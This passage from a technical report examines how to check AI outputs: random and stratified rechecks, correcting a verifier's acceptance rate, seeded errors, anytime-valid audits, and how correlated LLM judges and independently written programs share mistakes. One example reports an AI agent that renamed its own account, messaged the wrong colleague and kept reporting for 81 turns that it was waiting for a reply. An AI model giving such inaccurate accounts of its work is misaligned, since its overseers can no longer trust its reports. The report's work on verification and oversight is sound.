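### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

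In a simple random sample, every accepted change is equally likely to be selected, so the share of bad changes in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole group.

A stratified sample divides the outputs into groups and draws at random from each. Suppose 80 of the 780 accepted changes affect payments, and these include 10 of the 20 bad ones. If the team rechecks 30 payment changes and 30 of the others, the chance of finding no bad changes is less than 1%, compared with 20% if it draws 60 at random from all 780. The chance is lower because each payment change is much more likely to be in the sample.

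To estimate the total, the team has to weight the results. Each payment change in the sample stands for 80/30, or about 2.7 changes, and each of the others stands for about 23. Without weights, the estimated share of accepted changes that are bad would average 7%, when the true share is 2.6%. The weighted estimate is right on average. Splitting the sample this way helps the team find errors in payments, but it makes the estimate of the total no more precise than a simple random sample of 60 would. The standard error is about 15 changes, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 700 other changes, and the team checked only 30 of those.

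In a risk-targeted sample, a reviewer picks the outputs that look most likely to be wrong. Hand-picking this way may find the most errors per hour, but the results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. If a reviewer picks 60 suspicious changes and finds 8 bad ones, the team knows only that there are at least 8, since the other 720 could contain none or hundreds. A targeted sample can be used for an estimate only if every output has a known chance of selection above zero, so that the results can be weighted. A practical compromise is to spend most of the review time on suspicious cases and the rest on a random sample, and to estimate the error rate from the random sample alone.

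### Recovering the share of good outputs

A team that already knows its verifier's error rates can estimate the share of good outputs from the acceptance rate, without rechecking the new batch. Let $p$ be the share of good outputs, $T$ the true-acceptance rate and $F$ the false-acceptance rate, as before. The acceptance rate is $s = pT + (1-p)F$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{s - F}{T - F} = \frac{0.78 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = 0.80$$

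Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Papers often report a judge's raw acceptance rate as accuracy, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this rate is too high when good outputs are rare and too low when they are common. The raw rate of the verifier in the example is right only when two thirds of outputs are good. If 2% are good, the verifier still accepts 11.7%.

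The denominator, $T - F$, is Youden's index $J$. As $J$ approaches zero, the correction magnifies every error in the inputs. The table assumes that 80% of outputs are good, that the acceptance rate comes from a very large number of outputs, and that the team measured $T$ and $F$ on 100 good and 100 bad outputs with trustworthy labels.

| $T$ | $F$ | $J$ | Effect of a 1-point error in the acceptance rate | 95% margin of error |
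|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.85 | 1.2 points | ±4 points |
| 93.1% | 50.7% | 0.42 | 2.4 points | ±10 points |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 5 points | ±40 points |
| 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 10 points | ±80 points |

The second row uses the rates Iyengar measured for a randomly chosen LLM judge. If the team ignored the verifier and rechecked 200 random outputs, the margin would be about ±5.5 points, which is smaller than the margin in every row but the first. At $J = 0$ the verifier accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so the acceptance rate contains no information about $p$, and the formula divides by zero.

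The gate that Zhang and colleagues studied accepted every conversation. It could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, and it did not use the LLM judge's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the gate passed all of them, including 125 in which the judge had noted a suspected bug. A team that believed the gate accepted every good conversation and 80% of bad ones would estimate the share of good conversations as (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 100%.

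The correction also assumes that the error rates still hold for the new outputs. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, provided that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is good. A team can then measure $T$ and $F$ on whatever labelled examples it has. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the same assumption. GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, and the correction used error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs. The model had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so its true error rate on such pairs could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

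However, $F$ often depends on which model wrote the output, as the section on false acceptance described. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can then be badly misleading. On the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models increased the error. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

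Measuring $J$ separately for each model would have exposed the problem in biology, but this check isn't sufficient. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and their values of $J$ were close enough for the difference to be chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

A safer method, called prediction-powered inference, starts from the share of good outputs in a labelled sample of the model's own work. It then adjusts that share by the difference between the verifier's acceptance rate on all outputs and its rate on the sample. If the verifier is poor, the method gives this adjustment little weight and relies on the labels. In biology, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points. A better estimate may not be possible with a verifier whose $J$ is near zero, and a team with such a verifier would do better to spend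 its money on more labels.

### Seeded errors

A team can also measure the false-acceptance rate by planting known bad outputs in the stream and counting how many pass. If it adds 100 broken code changes and the verifier accepts 10, the estimated false-acceptance rate for such changes is 10%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. The team doesn't have to recheck outputs to find bad ones, which saves a lot of work when they are rare. Planted errors can also show whether human reviewers are still paying attention. The team must record them in a log that the reviewers can't see, and remove them before release.

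The measured rate applies only to the kind of error that somebody planted. In Iyengar's comparison of programming models, a team that seeded its stream with Vicuna-7B's mistakes would have concluded that the tests were excellent and underestimated the false-acceptance rate for GPT-4o by a factor of twenty. The current model's past errors are probably the best seeds, but they include only errors that somebody has already found.

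Seeding also doesn't show how many real bad outputs there are. For that, the team can plant good outputs as well, to measure $T$, and then apply the correction to the acceptance rate of the unplanted outputs. (The false claims that Bańka and Chudziak placed in their artificial reports were similar to seeds, but they weren't there to test a verifier.)

### Why rare errors are expensive to measure

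By the rule of three, it takes 300 checks with no errors to show that fewer than 1% of outputs are bad, and 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks take 500 hours. Estimating the error rate to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes many more checks. A team has to find about 100 errors, which means about 10,000 checks if the rate is 1% and 100,000 if it is 0.1%.

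Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a preprint from April, makes a stronger claim that is easy to misapply. It concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it says that it is 90% sure. Wang proves that with $m$ labelled answers and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, even the best method can be expected to misjudge the average gap between confidence and accuracy by roughly

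$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

in the worst case, leaving aside a logarithmic factor. $L$ limits how fast the gap can change as the stated confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many labels. For an ordinary error rate the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of $m$, so four times as many are enough.

On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy. (The formula with the stated inputs gives about 0.025 for calibration.) The cube root therefore doesn't apply to error rates. Wang still compares differences in accuracy with the calibration limit when concluding that 65% of rankings on individual MMLU subjects are noise. For example, Wang classes a gap between 78% and 89% accuracy on 390 economics questions as too small to verify, although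 it is about four standard errors wide.

The slogan that better models are harder to audit partly applies here. As errors get rarer, uncertainty about both the error rate and calibration shrinks in absolute terms. But people usually want precision in proportion to the error rate, and keeping that precision when the error rate halves takes twice as many labels to measure the error rate and four times as many to measure calibration.

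Wang also finds that poor calibration can't be detected until $m \times \varepsilon$, the sample size times the error rate, reaches about 1. At that point the sample contains one error on average and has a 63% chance of containing at least one. By the rule of three, raising that chance to 95% requires a product of 3.

The experiments in the preprint need rechecking. One model has a 100% error rate on WinoGrande, a benchmark whose questions each have two possible answers. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the most likely explanation is a scoring fault. The proofs don't depend on that result.

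### Stopping early

A reviewer who finds four errors in the first nine checks can't legitimately use an ordinary significance test to justify stopping there and reporting a problem. Someone who tests again after every check and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong. Double sampling allows one early stop, but only under a rule fixed in advance.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) presents a test that the auditor can stop at any time. It works like a series of bets. Suppose the system should be right at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of cases, and the auditor suspects that in some group it is right only 70% of the time. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct output multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about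 0.78. If the system meets its standard, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After four errors in nine checks, the stake is 3⁴ × 0.78⁵, or about 23, so the auditor can stop and conclude, at the usual 5% level, that the system misses its standard in some group.

The auditor may choose the next group based on earlier results, but has to draw the case at random from that group. Hand-picking individual outputs would invalidate the guarantee.

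Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories but learned to concentrate on the weak ones. With a required accuracy of 83%, someone checking a random sample would probably have concluded that the system was good enough on average.

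They report that the test can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. In their simulations, an auditor needed 15 to 25 observations when it had been told where the fault was, so most real audits will probably need more.

An auditor can stop early at any point to fail a system, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass it before a search budget chosen in advance has run out. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a failing group. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a planted fault. The results also can't be used to estimate the average error rate, because the cases are chosen to find failures. A team that needs both an early warning and an estimate should keep a separate random sample for the estimate.

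### Errors that remain

Rechecking a sample reveals only the errors that the recheck can detect. If someone rechecks the billing program by looking at invoices, every change that hides a second charge will look fine, however many changes are in the sample. Careful people also miss the kinds of errors they are looking for. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently review the same 80 conversations. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common, and seven of the eight disagreements turned out to be real defects that one annotator had missed. If the eight they agreed on were also real, the second annotator missed six or seven of the 15 defects, and a team relying on that annotator alone would have underestimated the defect rate by about 40%. Planting a few known errors in the sample would give some idea of what share the recheck misses.

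Rechecking a sample also leaves most of the errors uncorrected. A random sample of 60 accepted changes contains on average 1.5 of the 20 bad ones, so fixing those lowers the share of errors among accepted changes only from 2.6% to 2.4%. A partial audit can do more during training, as in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, because the corrections change what the model writes next. For outputs that people already use, the team has to either recheck the rest or find the cause of each error and use the log to trace the other changes that cause could have affected.

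## Redundancy: what further verifiers add

A sample recheck gives a second verdict on only some outputs. A team can also have two or more verifiers check every output. How much this helps depends on how the team combines the verdicts and whether the verifiers make the same mistakes.

### Combining the verdicts

Two verifiers with the rates of the worked example each accept 10% of bad changes and reject 5% of good ones. We assume for now that their errors are independent. If a change needs both acceptances, 1% of bad changes pass (0.1 × 0.1), but the false-rejection rate rises from 5% to about 9.8% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If one acceptance is enough, only 0.25% of good changes are rejected, but 19% of bad ones pass. A majority vote of three such verifiers lowers both error rates compared with a single verifier.

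| Rule | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Bad changes accepted, of 200 | Good changes rejected, of 800 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 5% | 20 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Both of two must accept | 1% | 9.8% | 2 | 78 | 1,780 |
| Either of two may accept | 19% | 0.25% | 38 | 2 | 1,220 |
| Two of three must accept | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6 | 6 | 2,112 |

The last column assumes that the team stops checking a change once its outcome is settled. Under the second rule, for example, the second verifier checks only the 780 changes that the first verifier accepts. The third rule applies the appeal described under false rejection to every rejected change.

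Compared with using a single verifier, requiring both verifiers to accept a change stops 18 more bad changes and loses 38 more good ones. Leaving aside the resources the extra checks use, requiring both is worthwhile if a bad change does more than about twice as much harm as losing a good one.

A team can also have a person review the changes on which the two verifiers disagree, which would be 112 of the 1,000. If the person judged all 112 correctly, only 2 bad changes would be accepted and only 2 good ones rejected, which is better than the majority vote.

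### When verifiers make the same mistakes

These figures are too optimistic if the verifiers tend to accept the same bad changes. Let $a$ be the false-acceptance rate of each verifier and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors on bad outputs, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both accept a bad output is

$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a) = 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.09 = 4.6\%$$

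for a correlation of 0.4. About 9 bad changes get through instead of 2. The second verifier accepts 10% of bad changes in general, but 46% of those that the first has already accepted.

Correlation between the verifiers' errors brings the error rates of every rule closer to those of a single verifier. When acceptance by either verifier is enough, a correlation of 0.4 lowers the false-acceptance rate from 19% to 15.4%, because the second verifier adds fewer false acceptances that the first didn't already make. At a correlation of 1, the second verifier makes the same errors as the first, so adding it changes nothing.

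A common summary of the loss is the effective number of votes. For $k$ verifiers whose errors have a mean correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The formula, which comes from survey sampling, gives the number of independent verifiers whose average vote would vary as much by chance as that of the $k$ correlated ones. At a correlation of 0.4, ten verifiers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 1/0.4 = 2.5.

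Groups of verifiers with the same effective number of votes can have different majority error rates. Suppose three verifiers each accept 10% of bad outputs, with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair. They have 1.67 effective votes, and any given pair both accept 4.6% of bad outputs. The share of bad outputs that a majority accepts is 3 × 4.6% minus twice the share that all three accept. That is 5.8% if the three unanimously accept 4% of bad outputs, and 7.8% if they unanimously accept 3%.

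### Panels of LLM judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much further verifiers add. Nine LLM judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes.

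The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. On the 319 items where all the judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would be wrong on about one such item in 5,000.

Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best member without labelled examples. The average judge in the study was right on 67.5% of the items, so the panel is clearly better than a judge picked at random. But a team with a few hundred labelled examples could probably use one good judge and do as well at a ninth of the cost. On two other collections of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

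Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes didn't help much either. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on one dataset, and less on the others.

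*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) used stronger judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better response in 92% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, on average. The errors they made were largely the same ones, with a mean correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth 1.41 independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues also combined six frontier judges with five smaller open-weight models. A frontier judge and an open-weight one had an average error correlation of only 0.07, and the mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.83 votes. Its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, however, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. The paper's introduction states that mixed panels gave the highest majority accuracy, but that holds only on its other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three frontier judges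 68.0%. (On RewardBench the difference amounts to about seven pairs, so it could be chance.)

The mixed panel can have more effective votes and still do worse because the effective number does not measure accuracy. The open-weight judges were right only about 66% of the time. In the extreme case, eleven coin flips give eleven effective votes but no information about the answer.

Correlation also affects how certain a comparison is. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on one pair are not independent observations. In one of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two sets of responses, while a test that counted each pair once did not. The two tests disagreed in this way in 28% of the resampled comparisons on one category of RewardBench, and in at most 2% on mathematics.

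### Shared difficulty and disputed labels

Judges can be marked wrong on the same items without sharing blind spots, because some items are hard for every judge and some reference labels are doubtful. Hard items harm a panel as much as shared blind spots do, since the errors coincide either way. But if the reference label is wrong, a verdict counted as a unanimous error may be correct.

Both studies tried to adjust for difficulty. When Kohli sorted the items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. With finer levels, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. But the items that people disagree about aren't necessarily hard for models. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how well the open-weight judges did on each pair. Adjusting for this left the correlation between frontier judges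 unchanged on RewardBench and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF. This measure is also imperfect, because what is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one.

Disputed labels are a more serious problem for Kohli's figures. The study deliberately included many contested items, and at least 80% of the people agreed on the answer for only 179 of the 1,000 items. If 45 people out of 100 choose one answer, 40 choose another and all nine judges choose the second, the study records nine errors. But even on the 179 clear items, the nine judges gave only 2.67 effective votes, so disputed labels can't be the whole explanation.

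Kohli also reports that panels of people have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the LLM judges. These panels are simulated by drawing ten labels for each item at random from the 100 people's answers. The draws for a given item are independent, so the labels can correlate only because some items are harder or more disputed than others. The panels' effective votes imply a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the judges. Differences between items may therefore account for roughly a fifth to a half of the judges' correlation. The comparison doesn't show how independent ten real reviewers would be, especially if they had the same training.

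Some evidence suggests that judges' errors overlap less when the labels are cleaner. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, removed criteria that nobody could label reliably and had two groups of people label the remaining 2,458 cases. The errors of leading judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding work, and some judges were strict where others were lenient. Even these overlaps suggest that the judges are not fully independent, because errors are rare in this test and independent judges would seldom make the same ones. Suppose that two judges each err 8% of the time, and that overlap means the errors they share as a fraction of all the errors either makes. Independent judges would then overlap by about 4%, and an overlap of 16.1% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.2.

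### Programs written independently

Software engineers ran into the same problem forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system uses the output that most versions agree on. The method should be extremely reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

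The programs were individually very good, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer compares numbers to limited precision. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) partly attributes the shared mistakes to ambiguities in the specification, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from such ambiguities. They attributed the two they described in detail to a poor understanding of numerical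 analysis and of geometry.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program. They thought it showed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless. They also describe systems that don't depend on a vote, such as the flap controls of the Airbus A310. Two programs ran on separate processors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. This works when there is a safe state to fall back on, and it fails only when both programs are wrong in the same way.

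*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Even so, voting seemed to help a lot. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times.

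The gain is less impressive on closer inspection. One program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the average of 387. The rest of the published figures fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 or so tests. On those tests, a vote of three fails whenever it includes at least two of the 18, which happens in 31% of all possible trios, while a single program picked at random fails 38% of the time. Voting therefore prevents almost all the failures caused by the isolated bad program but few of those caused by the shared fault.

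That mistake was mathematical. Many of the programs tested whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The fault appeared in all three languages and across several agents, so using a different model or language did not protect against it.

### More of the same, or a different kind of check

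Extra calls to similar judges can make checking slightly worse. Iyengar compared one call to a random judge from the pool of eight with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the vote raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A majority vote amplifies the verdict that most judges already give, and on this benchmark most judges accept many of the wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the typical wrong answer was less convincing, and the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. When the system could choose among 64 candidate answers, the vote raised its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points.

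More verifier calls, like a stricter threshold, make accepted answers more reliable only if they raise the ratio of the true acceptance rate to the false acceptance rate. A team can check whether they do on a few hundred labelled outputs before paying for nine calls per output.

Checks that use different evidence should share fewer errors. For the billing program, the team could run the tests, compare the invoices with the payment company's records, and ask an engineer to read the code. A check of a different kind can be worth having even if it is fairly weak. A second verifier with the same error rates as the first, and a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, would let through about 9 of the 20 bad changes that the first accepts. A check that accepts 30% of all bad changes, but whose errors are independent of the first verifier's, would let through only 6.

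There is little direct evidence that different kinds of check make different mistakes. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared training examples selected by running unit tests with examples selected by asking an LLM whether the code looked correct. The two sets produced about equally good models, which the paper interprets as a sign that the LLM picks up information the tests miss. That may be true, but two filters that make the same mistakes can also produce equally good models.

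A check that runs code is not always independent. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by language models concentrate on the kinds of error that language models make, and often miss bugs written by people. When a model writes both a program and its tests, it may well misunderstand the task in the same way twice. A human reviewer who reads the first verdict before forming an opinion can also repeat its mistakes, so it makes sense to hide that verdict until the second one is in.

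*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support. It examined 95 runs in which AI agents failed long tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In another of the paper's examples, an agent had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Any number of judges reading only those reports would probably have agreed that it was waiting, but checking the list of users would have exposed the mistake.

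Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges who read the unused evidence could have caught most of the errors. This is an informed guess, because nobody ran such judges. Instead, a language model read each record and decided which controls would have applied. The study also found that something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the faulty information in any of them, and an extra verifier is of no use if the system doesn't act on what it flags.

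For now, a team can only find out how much a second kind of check adds by measuring it, and the rechecked samples from the previous section are suitable for this. The most useful figure is the share of the first verifier's false acceptances that the second one catches. Like any result of a recheck, this figure leaves out errors the recheck can't recognise, including those caused by a shared wrong criterion.

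### Depth or breadth

Every extra check on one output takes time that could go to checking another. In the worked example, 20% of changes are bad and the verifier catches 90% of those, so the first check of a change stops a bad one 18% of the time. After a change has passed once, the chance that it is bad is only 2.6%. A second, independent check therefore stops a bad change about 2.3% of the time, or about 1.4% with a correlation of 0.4. As long as some changes are unchecked, checking one of them is 8 to 13 times as likely to stop a bad change as rechecking one that has passed.

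If the team can run only 500 checks for its 1,000 changes and releases the rest unchecked, checking 500 changes once leaves 110 bad changes in the release. Using the same 500 checks to put about 281 changes through both verifiers leaves 144.

The answer changes if the team holds back whatever it hasn't checked. Single checks then release 390 changes, of which 2.6% are bad. Double checks release only about 200, of which 0.3% are bad if the errors are independent and about 1.2% if they have a correlation of 0.4. Whether the cleaner batch is worth losing nearly half the output depends on how much harm a bad change does.

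High stakes can also justify checking one output twice before others have been checked once. If an error in a payment change does fifty times as much harm as an error in the wording of a help page, a second check on the payment change prevents more harm on average than a first check on the help page, even with the correlated verifier.

Iyengar's planning experiments involve a similar choice, between generating more answers and checking each answer more often. When a judge call cost the same as a new answer, plans with nine calls per answer scored 1.7 percentage points below the best plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Plans with one call per answer nearly matched the best plan on MATH-500 but scored 2.6 points below it on GPQA. Nine calls were never the best choice on either benchmark, even though extra calls improved the verdicts on GPQA, because spending the same money on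 new answers raised the score more.
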